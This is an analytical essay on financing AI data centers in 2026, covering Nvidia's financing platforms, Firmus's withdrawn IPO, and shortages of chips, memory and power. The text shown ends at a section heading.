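The chips would be the main collateral. Rigsby explains in *Nvidia and Wall Street Launch a $500 Billion AI Infrastructure Financing Push* that borrowers would have to use system designs specified by Nvidia so that another operator could take over the equipment after a default. The lender could then rent the chips to someone else, which is an advantage over custom AI chips.

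Nvidia argues that its chips keep their value well. It introduced the A100 in 2020, and customers still use it commercially and sign up to use it for several more years. The price of a one-year rental of the H100, a later model, rose 38%, from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to about $2.35 in March 2026.

The rental prices are less reassuring than they look because they rose during a shortage. Skeptics quoted by Advisor Perspectives (2026) think record demand has inflated the value of the chips and worry about an oversupply of computing power years from now. If a lender sized a loan using the March price and required debt service coverage of 1.3, the borrower would need about $1.81 an hour to make its payments, ignoring running costs. If the price then returned to its level five months before March, the borrower would fall short unless its customers had signed long contracts at the higher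 price.

Scarce chips are good security for a loan. When chips become plentiful, their rental and resale prices are likely to fall, and lenders will lend less against them. The end of the chip shortage could therefore make it harder for weak borrowers to raise money, which gives some support to Hock Tan's forecast.

The law firm BCLP (2026) advises lenders to ask whether repayment depends on project income, lease payments, the equipment's remaining value or a company's support. For Nvidia's platforms, repayment would depend partly on all four, and company support is the most contentious.

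Nvidia says it may provide "residual-value support" for up to 25% of a project. Residual value is what the equipment is still worth later. The company has not published a formula, and there are at least two plausible readings. Nvidia might promise that the chips will sell for at least 25% of the project's original cost, or it might cover the lenders' losses up to 25% of that cost. The table applies both readings to a hypothetical $10 billion project whose owner defaults while owing $6 billion. It assumes that lenders recover nothing from the owner except the chips. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

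| Chips sell for | Minimum price: Nvidia pays | Minimum price: lenders lose | Loss cover: Nvidia pays | Loss cover: lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A promise like Broadcom's in October guarantees 72.5% of the amount outstanding, so the lenders would lose $1.65 billion in either case. If the chips became nearly worthless, the lenders would lose much less under Broadcom's promise than under either version of Nvidia's.

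### The comparison with telecom equipment makers

Critics call the plan circular financing, the same objection they raised to Broadcom's deals. When a supplier helps pay for its customers' purchases, investors who judge demand by its sales can overestimate how many customers would buy without help. Roytburg (2026) writes that Nvidia sold the picks and shovels of the AI boom and now wants Wall Street to work out how buyers can keep paying for them.

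The usual precedent is the telecom boom of the late 1990s. In 1998 Lucent, then the largest American maker of telephone equipment, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young phone company that was buying Lucent's equipment. By 2000 Lucent had promised customers roughly $8 billion in loans and guarantees, about a quarter of its yearly revenue. Nortel and other suppliers made similar deals. Many young phone companies, including Winstar in April 2001, went bankrupt when investors stopped funding them. Lucent lost money on the loans and also lost future orders, and its revenue more than halved in two years.

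Nvidia says its plan is designed to address this concern. It argues that the demand comes from labs, cloud providers, businesses and countries that use AI, and that the firms providing the capital would judge each project independently.

The plan's terms support the point about outside investors. Lucent judged for itself whether Winstar was a sound borrower, and it had an obvious reason to be generous. Under Nvidia's plan, firms that make nothing from selling chips would have to decide that the customer can pay, and they or their clients would bear most of the loss if they were wrong. But no outside investor had made that decision through the platforms by mid-November, so the plan does not yet provide evidence that independent lenders agree with Nvidia about its customers.

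The claim that demand is real is weaker, because demand was also real in the telecom boom. Phone companies wanted Lucent's equipment, but their own customers didn't pay them enough to cover the debt. Nvidia's sales figures are a better argument. It reached $116 billion of quarterly revenue without any money from the platforms, so most of its current sales can't be a product of this plan, though some may depend on its other support for customers.

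Nvidia's other support for its customers looks more like Lucent's. In August Nvidia also announced a guarantee of up to $105 billion to build an OpenAI data center campus in Ohio. In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia's equipment there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Nvidia owns shares in some of its customers too, including the Australian company Firmus.

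The Ohio guarantee is still safer than a loan because it takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, and it grows as construction proceeds. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) puts the maximum for all such guarantees at $118 billion, about a quarter of Nvidia's yearly revenue at its latest pace. Lucent's promises in 2000 were almost the same share of its revenue.

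But Nvidia can afford far more than Lucent could. Lucent was spending more cash than its business brought in, while Nvidia had $44 billion of free cash flow in its latest quarter, according to Tiarsmith's *Kevin O'Leary Says "The Bank Of Nvidia Is Closed"* (2026). At that rate, Nvidia could pay the full $118 billion in about eight months. If the platforms also reached $500 billion and Nvidia backed a quarter of that, the total would be $243 billion, or almost 17 months of free cash flow. Nvidia would take on those promises over several years, but a slump that made them fall due would also reduce its cash flow. The telecom comparison therefore fits the kind of risk Nvidia is taking, but probably exaggerates the danger to Nvidia.

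### Why the platforms had not lent anything

The main obstacle was how to divide the risk. 金融界 reported in November that investors wanted Nvidia to cover more than 25% of a project's cost. In June, Apollo and Blackstone had arranged a deal in which Broadcom backed as much as 83% of the debt. Nvidia was asking investors to lend to similar customers with less than a third of that protection. Nvidia's chips are easier to resell, which justifies some of the difference, but the investors evidently didn't think it justified all of it.

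Lenders had also become more cautious about whether AI companies could repay their debts. Nvidia, the supplier with the most to gain from the Ohio project, was becoming more cautious about taking on risk too. Reuters' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026) reports that Kress, the finance chief, had resisted Huang's large AI investments, and that the company cut its proposed support for the project from $250 billion to $120 billion. The $105 billion guarantee may be only part of that support.

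Huang resigned on 12 November amid a scandal, and Kress took over as interim chief executive. The following week she said Nvidia was assessing future investments and guarantees strictly and would be more careful about them. Nvidia is therefore less likely to offer the extra protection investors want. Kress did not go as far as the investor Kevin O'Leary, who concluded that "the bank of NVIDIA is closed". By 20 November, Nvidia's share price had fallen 43% in a month and staff at the US securities regulator were looking into its accounting, both of which may also make lenders wait.

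However, the change of leadership can't explain the lack of deals between August and early November. Three months is not long for a new kind of financing, and Nvidia had promised the money only "over time". But Goldman Sachs, Blackstone and Apollo had started work well before August, so ordinary paperwork doesn't fully explain the delay.

### Whether buyers or lenders were the problem

The plan is fairly good evidence that some chip buyers lacked money. Nvidia's statements about uneven access to capital are weak evidence on their own, since the company was promoting a financing scheme. Its offer to guarantee up to a quarter of a project is stronger evidence, because a company has little reason to take on that risk if its customers can borrow easily without help.

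The plan is weaker evidence that investors were ready to supply the money. Other banks wanted to take part. Morgan Stanley announced its own framework for financing AI infrastructure minutes after Nvidia's announcement, and JPMorgan was discussing how it could get involved. But banks earn fees for arranging loans and often sell the debt to others, so their interest shows that they expected business, not that they wanted to hold the risk. Lenders did commit large sums for Anthropic's Broadcom chips in the same months, but a strong company backed most of the senior debt. Lenders seem to have had enough money for AI chips but too little confidence in the companies using them.

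There is no sign that this reduced the number of chips Nvidia sold. Its net income rose from $59.7 billion to $64.9 billion in the quarter to October, even though the platforms had lent nothing. As long as chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell the ones a start-up can't finance to a richer customer, so a lack of money affects who gets the chips more than how many data centers the industry can equip.

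## Firmus's withdrawn share sale and the position of smaller builders

In October 2026 Firmus, an Australian data center company backed by Nvidia, tried to raise $5 billion in its first sale of shares to the public. It withdrew the sale on 9 October, three days before the Singapore panel, because too few investors wanted the shares at its asking price. This is the clearest example from those weeks of investors turning down a builder of AI data centers.

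### A small company with an $8.3 billion chip order

Firmus started in 2019 as a bitcoin miner in Sydney (Sean, 2026, *What Does Firmus Do?*). It now buys Nvidia systems, installs them in buildings it owns or leases, and rents them to AI companies. Its customers, which include Meta and OpenAI, sign contracts for several years and have to pay for the capacity they reserve even if they don't use it.

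Firmus has two sites running, in Melbourne and Singapore, with a combined capacity of 46 megawatts. Five more projects would add about 865 megawatts in Tasmania, Kuala Lumpur and the Indonesian island of Batam. Investors would therefore have been buying a company with about 95% of its capacity not yet running. In the year to June 2026 it lost $68.2 million on revenue of $50.8 million. The Star's *Australia's Firmus expects $77 million first-half loss* (2026) cites a draft prospectus that forecast a further $77 million loss for the following six months.

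Firmus has committed to buying $8.3 billion of chips for Batam alone, which is about 163 times its revenue for the year. It must pay up to $550 million of that in advance by December 2026. Customers start paying only when they get working computers, so Firmus needs the money before then.

Firmus had already secured a $10 billion loan facility led by Blackstone in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia-backed Firmus targets $2bn ASX IPO after locking in $505m equity*. The article links the loan to a plan for sites in Australia, so the money may not cover the chips for Batam.

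A failed $5 billion share sale can hold up much more than $5 billion of construction, because loans rarely pay for a whole project. In the earlier example of chips costing $120, the lender provided $100 and shareholders $20. At that ratio, each $1 billion Firmus fails to raise from shareholders could leave $5 billion of loans out of reach. With the stricter lender in that example, the figure is about $2 billion.

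### The price Firmus asked

Firmus's valuation nearly doubled between April and August 2026. In April the company sold $505 million of shares privately at a valuation of $5.5 billion, and it planned to raise $2 billion by listing on the stock exchange in June or July. Another private round at the start of August valued it at $10.5 billion. By mid-September it wanted to raise up to $5 billion from the listing, according to *Firmus seeks $5bn in its ASX float at a $10.5bn value* (Dina, 2026).

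Firmus then set out to sell the shares at A$11 each, which valued the company at US$30.6 billion, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed Firmus scraps US$5 billion Australian IPO on poor demand* (2026). That was nearly three times the August valuation and about 600 times the past year's revenue.

The draft prospectus justified the $30.6 billion valuation with a forecast of $5 billion in annual earnings within five years. If investors want an average return of 20% a year, the company has to be worth about $76 billion in five years, or 15 times the forecast earnings. Suppose they think it will be worth that much if everything goes to plan, and nothing otherwise. They should then pay $30.6 billion only if they are certain of success. At a one-in-three chance, they should pay about $10.2 billion, close to the August valuation. The example is crude, but it shows how much confidence the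 new price required. Joseph Koh, a portfolio manager at Blackwattle Investment Partners who considered the shares but didn't bid, said the price assumed "near flawless execution".

Firmus planned to allocate half the shares in its IPO to existing investors, according to iTnews' *Australia's Firmus to allocate half of IPO to existing investors*, so new investors had to put in only about $2.5 billion. The existing investors' willingness to buy is weak evidence that the price was fair, because a high listing price would have raised the value of the shares they already held.

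### Four explanations for the weak demand

Firmus blamed the withdrawal on market volatility and conditions, and said the terms did not reflect the strength of its business and long-term prospects. The second reason suggests that the board could have raised money on worse terms than it wanted but chose not to.

Most reports suggest that Firmus withdrew the sale because the shares were too expensive. The Queenslander's *Hero to zero* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to investors' doubts about the valuation. The Bull's *Firmus IPO Officially Shelved* (2026) reports that institutions rejected "aggressive pricing" and points to a gap between what private investors and stock market investors would pay for such companies.

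Doubts about Firmus itself are hard to separate from the price, because they are reasons to pay less. The company had no record of building AI data centers, and both of its working sites are leased. Investors also had trouble establishing how much business it had signed:

| Expected revenue | What it covers | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $25–30 billion | Customer agreements over the first six years of the Batam partnership with Nvidia | Firmus, June 2026 |
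| $19.4 billion | Future contracts with big technology companies | Directors' letter in the annual accounts |
| $72.8 billion | Contracted revenue | Reportedly the offer document |

*Australia’s AI startup Firmus and Singapore-based DayOne to build Indonesia data centre* (The Business Times, 2026) gives the Batam figure, and Sean gives the other two. The totals may differ for legitimate reasons, such as their dates or the customers they include. But an investor who trusted the lowest figure would value the company very differently from one who trusted the highest.

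If at least the Batam figure is right, the project looks very profitable. Revenue of $25–30 billion over six years is $4–5 billion a year, which would cover the $8.3 billion chip order in about two years, before rent, electricity and interest. Firmus still couldn't sell its shares at A$11, which suggests that investors doubted it could deliver the capacity on time or thought the price already reflected all of the profit.

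The timing may also have hurt the sale. Long-term US interest rates had climbed for months, and news about OpenAI's revenue had unsettled investors in AI shares that week. Rising rates do the most harm to companies whose profits are years away, because investors can earn more from safe bonds in the meantime. But a company whose listing fails has an obvious reason to blame the market, and without a similar company that listed successfully in the same week, it's hard to tell how much the timing mattered.

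The evidence for a wider retreat from AI infrastructure is weaker. Fund managers told The Business Times that the withdrawal reflected questions about Firmus rather than about AI. Cheng (2026) notes in *Firmus Technologies withdraws ASX IPO as investors question AI infrastructure risk* that companies elsewhere in Asia and the Pacific were still speeding up construction. Within three weeks, lenders had also backed the $63 billion package for Anthropic's chips and placed orders for several times the amount of Microsoft bonds on offer.

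But those deals relied on much stronger companies, so investors may still be retreating from small builders. Lambda, the start-up with the Kansas City data center, struggled to sell even a small bond issue. Investors seem to have become choosier about young AI cloud companies in general just as Firmus asked them for a record price.

### What Firmus did next

On the day of the withdrawal, Firmus was discussing a private fundraising of $2–3 billion with its existing investors, according to TMTPost's *据称Firmus在搁置IPO计划后寻求融资至多30亿美元*. The deal might combine shares and debt. These investors had planned to buy about half of the listing, or $2.5 billion, roughly the amount Firmus was now seeking from them.

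That sum might be enough for the Batam chips. At the loan ratios used above, shareholders would have to provide between $1.4 billion and $2.7 billion of the $8.3 billion. Little would then be left for the other four projects, and a lender may be stricter with a company that has just failed to sell its shares.

Nvidia was also in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Firmus, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Back GPU Cloud Provider Firmus After Investors Balk*. Much of that money could return to Nvidia as payment for chips, as with its other support for customers. The investment would help Firmus with the December payments, but it would be little evidence that independent investors had changed their minds.

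Firmus was still looking for private money on 15 November, when Sean said cash was the step where the company was stuck. The delay was also costly because some investors were entitled to bonus shares if Firmus hadn't listed by 30 November. Australia's securities regulator was talking to the bankers who had handled the sale but had not opened a formal investigation, according to iTnews' *ASIC talking to bankers over failed Firmus IPO*.

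*Scrapped Firmus float casts doubt on billions in AI data centre builds* (Cedar News, 2026) reports that Firmus's filings with the regulator put billions of dollars of its chip purchases in doubt. Firmus had signed customers and ordered chips, but it lacked the cash to pay for the chips. Money therefore looks like the binding constraint for Firmus, though it wasn't for Alphabet or Anthropic. However, the board was partly responsible for this constraint. If Firmus had sold $5 billion of shares at the August valuation, new investors would have owned about 32% of the company, against 16% at the price it wanted. Firmus could have raised at least some money, but its owners didn't want to give up that much of the company.

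### How CoreWeave got its money

CoreWeave, a much larger American company that rents out AI computing, also met weak demand when it first offered shares to the public in March 2025, but it went ahead with the sale. Like Firmus, it began as a cryptocurrency miner. It had hoped to sell 49 million shares at $47 to $55 each, but it cut the price to $40 and the number to 37.5 million, and raised $1.5 billion. Nvidia, already a shareholder, reportedly ordered $250 million of the shares.

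CoreWeave's price was also easier to justify, because it valued the company at about $23 billion, 12 times its 2024 revenue of $1.9 billion. CoreWeave had priced its shares about 22% below the middle of its range. The same cut would still have valued Firmus at $24 billion, more than twice the valuation private investors had paid in August, so it might not have been enough.

After it listed, CoreWeave could borrow on a large scale. In July 2025 it announced a $2.6 billion loan from a group of banks to buy equipment for its work for OpenAI, which had agreed that March to pay it up to $11.9 billion. The interest rate was four percentage points above a benchmark for overnight lending, or a little over 8% at the time. The lenders had a claim on the equipment and on the income from the contract. CoreWeave also sold unsecured bonds at 9% interest the same month.

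CoreWeave's 2025 loan shows what lenders want from a company of this kind, but not what CoreWeave would have paid in October 2026, because it has borrowed again since and rates have changed. Lenders can't gain more than the agreed interest, so they care less about how large the company might become than about whether one customer will pay for one set of machines. A shareholder who pays 600 times revenue, by contrast, needs nearly the whole growth plan to succeed.

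This also explains how Firmus could have a $10 billion loan facility and still fail to sell $5 billion of shares. OpenAI is a customer of both Firmus and CoreWeave, so customer quality can't explain much of the difference between them. CoreWeave already ran more than 30 data centers when it listed, so investors could check how it performed, while Firmus's investors had to rely mostly on a prospectus.

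### Intel's sale of more shares than it had planned

In August, two months before Firmus withdrew its share sale, Intel raised about $20 billion by selling shares at $95 each. That was $5 billion more than it had first sought. Intel's Lip-Bu Tan called capital a challenge only weeks later.

Intel's shares trade every day, so a buyer can compare the offer with the market price and sell the next morning. Firmus's shares had no market price, so investors could compare the offer only with valuations from private rounds, the latest of which was about a third of what Firmus was asking. Anyone who bought at A$11 risked seeing the shares trade for less on the first day. Intel also had more orders than it could fill and factories that investors could inspect.

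The Federal Reserve raised interest rates between the two sales, and investors may have been more cautious in October than in August. But Meta's share price fell only slightly when the company announced a much larger share sale in late October, after rates had risen. So a general rise in caution can't explain most of the gap between Firmus and companies like these.

### Why one market treats borrowers so differently

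Investors usually require only a little extra return for the risks specific to a large company. Even Oracle, the weakest borrower among the large cloud companies, mainly had to pay higher interest. For a small builder, the extra return can be so high that its owners would rather wait, or that the project could never earn it back.

Small builders also find it harder to delay raising money. Microsoft can postpone a bond sale for months and pay for construction from its cash flow in the meantime. Firmus had almost no income and advance payments due within weeks, and every investor who read its accounts knew this. That weakens its position in any negotiation, even with investors who believe in its plans.

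The best way for a young company to win over lenders is to get one site running and show them the results. Firmus had barely begun to do this. Its Melbourne site, which serves Meta, accounts for 42 of its 46 megawatts, yet the company recorded only $1,327 of revenue in Australia in the year to June. A year of rent from Meta would give investors far better evidence than a forecast, but payment for the Batam chips was due before Firmus could collect it.

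## Whether chips, memory and electricity are still the tighter limit

Firmus ran short of money, but Hock Tan's warning was about the whole industry. Whether it comes true depends partly on how soon the physical shortages end. On the panel in Singapore, 郑 reports, Tan said memory might no longer be scarce in about a year and the wafer shortage might ease in 2028 or 2029. He also expected electricity supply to improve, apparently without naming a year.

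Tan also expected demand for computing to exceed supply until 2029 or even 2030. These forecasts are compatible, because a shortage can ease for years before it ends. Suppose buyers want 200 chips and factories can make 100. Two years later, buyers want 400 and factories make 300. The factories now fill three quarters of the orders instead of half, but buyers are still 100 chips short.

Computing also stays scarce until all its inputs are plentiful. If memory becomes plentiful in late 2027, wafers in 2029 and electricity in 2030, the shortage lasts until 2030.

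If hardware stays scarce that long, a lack of money would mainly hold back builders with weak finances, such as Firmus, rather than the industry as a whole. Money could become the main limit sooner if lenders and shareholders pulled back so far that suppliers ran out of buyers.

### What Tan told analysts in September

On Broadcom's quarterly earnings call on 2 September, less than six weeks before the panel, Tan said he expected AI revenue of about $115 billion in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in November 2026, and $230 billion in the year after. Each figure is about double the previous year's. He said Broadcom had secured the supply for both years, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, but added, "Our demand actually exceeds this outlook, and we will work to improve supply".

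When an analyst asked what could push the numbers higher, Tan replied that "we can ship significantly more", but that he wondered whether customers would deploy the chips on time. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) gives the same quotation. Tan may have meant that customers would take many more chips if Broadcom could make them, since the remark comes directly after the word "demand" in the transcript. That fits his promise to improve supply better than the more obvious reading, that Broadcom had chips to spare.

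Tan's doubts about deployment concerned what the industry calls land, power and shell, meaning a site, its electricity, and the empty building that will house the computers. These take a long time to prepare, and Tan said their availability "dictates specific timing of when this capacity gets deployed". Broadcom therefore checks how much of each a customer has before including that customer's plans in its forecast.

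Broadcom's customers want about 30 gigawatts of its chips over the two fiscal years, though Tan expected them to get somewhat less than that into operation. Later in the call, he said Broadcom sells $20–30 billion of products per gigawatt. At that price, its forecast revenue of $345 billion would cover 12 to 17 gigawatts, so around half of what customers want would not arrive in time. These figures are loose, because earlier in the call he had seemed to accept an analyst's estimate of $11–12 billion per gigawatt, which would cover all 30.

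Another analyst asked which constraints affected the forecast. Tan named sites and power, advanced chips, memory and substrates (the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of the machine). He said "each might become a bottleneck", depending on the time. He did not list money. Either his view changed over the next six weeks, or he was looking further ahead when he spoke in Singapore.

Elsewhere in the call, Tan said that four of Broadcom's six customers for custom AI chips could fund their own purchases, but that Anthropic and OpenAI needed help. Those two account for about 6 of the 10 gigawatts planned for 2027 and about 15 of the 20 planned for 2028. Broadcom's growth therefore depends more each year on the customers who find it hardest to raise money. This gave Tan good reason to worry more about capital than other chip suppliers did, even while his factories couldn't keep up with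 demand.

### Advanced wafers and packaging

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and almost every other company that designs AI chips. In March 2026, Natarajan Ramachandran, a product marketing director at Broadcom, said that TSMC was "hitting" its production limits and that a few years earlier he would have called its capacity "infinite" (Fine Day Radio). In June, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, warned that chip supply would fall short of AI demand for years, according to The Business Times' *TSMC CEO warns chip supply won’t meet AI-fuelled demand for years* (2026).

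On 15 October, three days after the Singapore panel, Wei said the gap was still large. He said he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded (郑, *台积电季度净利润创新高*, 2026). *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) reports a gloomier forecast from the same call, that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

New plants can't quickly change that. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way. It had finished the building for its second Arizona plant and was installing equipment, with production due in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC had also just announced a plant in Tainan, Taiwan, which should start production about a year and a half later, in the first half of 2028. The machines for such plants are also in short supply. Tan's date of 2028 or 2029 for wafers looks reasonable, since several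 of these plants should be running by then.

Until they open, AI chips can get more wafers mainly by taking them from other products, and there isn't much left to take. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI, already brings in 68% of TSMC's revenue, and smartphones bring in 21%. If TSMC switched all its smartphone production to high-performance computing at unchanged prices, computing revenue would rise by only about 31%. Broadcom wants to double its AI sales in each of the next two years and may manage that by taking wafers from competitors, but the industry as a whole can't grow that way.

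A finished wafer also needs packaging. For AI chips, this means mounting processors and stacks of memory side by side on a shared base so that data can move between them quickly. Wei said TSMC was already mass-producing packages five times as large as the area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure. He thought no other company could do this yet, which would leave customers who need such packages with only one supplier. TSMC plans 13 more plants in Taiwan for advanced chips and packaging, and Broadcom is about to start making substrates in Singapore to relieve its own shortage.

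Broadcom's supply is more secure than that of most buyers. According to BTW Media, by the spring it had secured its own wafers, memory and substrates through 2028, though this is separate from scarcity across the industry. Those contracts may have made Tan less worried about chips than the chief executive of a company without them would be.

### Memory

AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit right next to the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. The South Korean company SK hynix is one of the main manufacturers. Chey Tae-won, the chairman of its parent, SK Group, expected memory supply to stay tight until at least 2030, according to TechRepublic's *Broadcom’s AI Chip Guidance Raises APAC Supply-Chain Questions*. SK hynix planned to double its wafer capacity within five years, which is about 15% a year and far slower than the growth Broadcom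 expects in its AI sales.

The supply of memory for AI can grow faster than total memory supply if manufacturers make less for other devices. This would raise prices elsewhere, and seems to have done so. *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply* (Fan, 2026) reports a September warning from Intel's Lip-Bu Tan that the memory shortage could be worse in 2027 than in 2026. Higher costs had already reached smartphones and notebook computers. At the Singapore panel he expected growth in memory to slow before growth in other chips, but the slowdown could come after a difficult 2027.

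Later in October, SK hynix forecast that demand would exceed supply through 2030. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that long-term agreements already covered more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. The agreements involve 14 major customers (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*). But *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030* (Schoon, 2026) reports that the company is sold out through 2029. Perhaps customers have asked for everything it can make but haven't all signed contracts. Evertiq's figure is safer to use because it is more specific.

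A memory manufacturer gains when customers expect a long shortage, because they then sign long contracts at high prices. But SK hynix was also preparing to spend money on that expectation. In mid-November, after Nvidia's change of chief executive had unsettled the industry, it was discussing orders for more equipment to bond, cut and test its newest high-bandwidth memory, according to *“AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다* (권, 2026). It planned to have the equipment running in the first half of 2027.

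That quick expansion somewhat supports Hock Tan's hope that memory will be easier to get by late 2027. So does a forecast by HP's finance chief, reported in a CRN headline, that memory costs would rise more slowly from then on. But costs would still be rising, and the assembly steps that SK hynix is expanding are only part of making memory. Tan's forecast for memory looks like his most optimistic.

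### Processors

An AI server also needs ordinary central processing units, and Intel could fill only half of its orders for them in September. In the spring, constraints had raised the prices of Intel's server products by 10% and delayed deliveries from AMD, according to Capacity Global. Switching to AMD doesn't spare buyers the wafer shortage, because AMD relies on TSMC. Lip-Bu Tan expected AI chips in general to remain scarce for another two or three years, 박 reports.

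Intel's figure probably overstates the shortage. A customer who expects to receive half of an order has a reason to order twice as much, or to place the same order with two suppliers. If Intel can make 100 processors and has orders for 200, including 60 duplicates, real demand is 140 and Intel can meet about 71% of it. That is still a serious shortage, but it could end much sooner than if every order were real, because customers cancel their duplicates as soon as they expect prompt delivery.

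### Electricity, grid connections and sites

Connecting a large data center to the grid can require new power lines, substations and power plants. Each needs permits, equipment and construction crews, so a company that decides to build today may wait years for power. Local restrictions like those passed in the November elections can also rule out sites.

Former Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger, now at the investment firm Playground Global, considers AI demand almost unlimited and calls energy "the only real limiter", according to The Next Web's *AI bosses say demand is ‘almost unlimited’*. Taken literally, his claim about energy is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. The same article reports that Lumentum, which makes optical parts for data centers, is sold out for five years. Hock Tan said in September that demand for lasers was also outrunning supply, and Broadcom is more than tripling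 its capacity to make them.

Gelsinger could still be right despite the full order books, because builders order parts well ahead, for sites that will open in 2028 or later. Electricity could therefore limit what opens in 2026 even while suppliers turn away orders for later years. On 7 October a Wallstreetcn headline described a risk that American builders would install racks of AI equipment and then be unable to power them. Broadcom's caution about its own forecast suggests Tan took this possibility seriously.

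The size of the electricity shortage is harder to estimate. Intel and SK hynix give figures for how much of their output customers have ordered, but neither Gelsinger nor Tan gave a figure for the missing power. The shortage also varies by region, so one builder may wait years for a power connection while another elsewhere has a site ready but no chips to put in it.

### TSMC's answer to worries about money

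TSMC made the best argument that physical supply still limits construction. In the days before its call on 15 October, chip shares in Asia fell sharply, partly because investors feared that AI companies would struggle to fund their plans. TSMC replied that it had seen no sign of slowing demand, according to 박.

TSMC estimates demand by considering customers' requests along with the cloud companies' capital spending and finances, the progress of their data centers and the supply of power. It had also sent a team to check on electricity and construction in the United States. After allowing for all this, it still estimated that demand exceeded what it could make.

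If the estimate is sound, enough customers have the money and electricity to use every advanced wafer that TSMC can produce. In that case, money can't be the binding constraint on the industry as a whole, even if it limits a company like Firmus. TSMC also expected fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3–54.3 billion, with a midpoint about 14% above third-quarter revenue.

TSMC sells chips and was trying to reassure investors, but it would lose more than most sellers if its optimism proved wrong. It planned $60–64 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, and much of the new capacity would stand idle if customers failed to pay for the chips. The average analyst forecast for 2027 was $75 billion. If TSMC doubted its customers' finances, it would probably build more slowly.

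TSMC said it examined the finances of cloud companies, which include the industry's strongest borrowers. It is much harder to check whether a frontier lab will be able to lease chips in 2028 with loans that nobody has arranged yet. By Tan's account, Anthropic and OpenAI will make up most of Broadcom's planned deployments that year. TSMC's evidence is therefore strong for 2026 and most of 2027, but weaker for the years in which Tan expects the wafer shortage to ease.

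### How to tell a shortage of money from a shortage of chips

Prices and delivery times should change differently depending on what limits construction. The table shows the changes to expect if a single limit dominates.

| Main limit | Chip deliveries and prices | Data center sites | Rent for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips or memory | Long waits, high prices | Some have power but no chips | High |
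| Electricity or sites | Waits shorten, prices fall | Long queues for power | High |
| Money | Waits shorten, prices fall | Builders postpone or abandon projects | High |
| Demand from AI users | Waits shorten, prices fall | Some have chips but no tenants | Low |

Short waits and falling prices for chips would show that chips were no longer the limit, but not what had replaced them. The rent that users pay for computing would help identify the cause. If rents stayed high while chip makers had unsold stock, users would still want more data centers, and something other than chips would be stopping builders from providing them. If rents fell as well, weak demand would be the likelier explanation. Hock Tan thinks demand could weaken if customers adopt AI more slowly than expected or models stop improving, 李 reports.

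In late 2026 the evidence on chips mostly matched the top row. SK hynix and TSMC had more demand than they could meet, and Intel had a long backlog. Meta's plan to sell its excess AI computing capacity, mentioned in The Next Web, is weak evidence in the other direction. According to the article, investors could see the plan as a sensible way to earn money or as an admission that Meta had bought too much.

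A project that stops for lack of funds is more direct evidence of a financial limit, but outsiders have to establish that money was the cause. The clearest case would be lenders refusing to fund a builder that already has signed customers, a power connection and a delivery date for its chips. Firmus came close, but its case is less clear because its owners refused to accept a lower share price.

Even a clear case would be weak evidence about the industry while suppliers have a queue, because the next customer in line would take the chips. At Intel's reported level of orders, half of the demand could disappear before it sold fewer processors. If 60 of its 200 orders were duplicates, as in the earlier example, that share would be about 29% of the real demand. A shortage of money could therefore become widespread before suppliers' sales fell.

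Long-term contracts could hide a shortage of capital. Customers with agreements for SK hynix's 2027 output may have to keep buying even if their finances get worse, so its revenue might not fall until long after new projects had stopped. Earlier signs would be customers asking to postpone deliveries or reselling chips they had reserved. Finished chips sitting in warehouses would be harder to interpret, because customers might be waiting for either power or money.

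### How shortages increase the money builders need

The two kinds of limit also affect each other. SK hynix's revenue in the third quarter was 328% higher than a year earlier. Memory factories can't quadruple their output in a year, so much of the increase must have come from higher prices and a shift to more expensive products. If the company made 30% more memory, its average price would have more than tripled.

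Its operating margin was 80%, so memory that sold for $100 cost about $20 to make and sell. With a margin of 40%, the same memory would have sold for about $33. If the imaginary $10 billion data center spends $1.5 billion on memory at the higher price, it would spend $500 million at the lower price. The memory shortage would then account for $1 billion of what the builder has to raise, a tenth of the project's cost.

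Lenders may not cover any of that extra cost, since expected income limits the size of a loan and higher chip prices alone don't raise that income. In the earlier example, a builder paid $120 for chips with a $100 loan and $20 from shareholders. If a shortage raises the price by 10%, to $132, and expected income stays the same, shareholders have to provide $32, which is 60% more than before.

Shortages often raise the rent for computing as well. If income also rises by 10% and the lender counts on the increase, the loan grows to $110 and shareholders need to put in only $22. A cautious lender won't count on it, so builders without much money of their own may have to buy at shortage prices while borrowing only what rents after the shortage would support.

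Scarcity can also make buyers pay earlier. A supplier with a long queue can ask for money in advance and give a customer's place to someone else if the customer refuses. Paying in advance is hard for a company with as little income as Firmus.

Delays add further costs. If a builder buys $6 billion of chips and then waits six months for a power connection, it owes $240 million in interest at 8%. The chips also lose a tenth of a five-year working life, worth about $600 million, before they earn anything. The builder may need another loan to get through the delay. Its lenders would see a company that couldn't meet its payments, although the late power connection caused the shortfall.

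## Whether AI labs and their customers earn enough to attract the money

Doubtful returns may be causing the shortage of capital for AI. If so, new lending schemes will help builders only a little, and capital will become available once customers pay enough for AI. Much of the new computing power is ultimately for OpenAI and Anthropic, as Phillips (2026) notes in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, so their finances are a good test of this view.

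### OpenAI's $50 billion of annualized revenue

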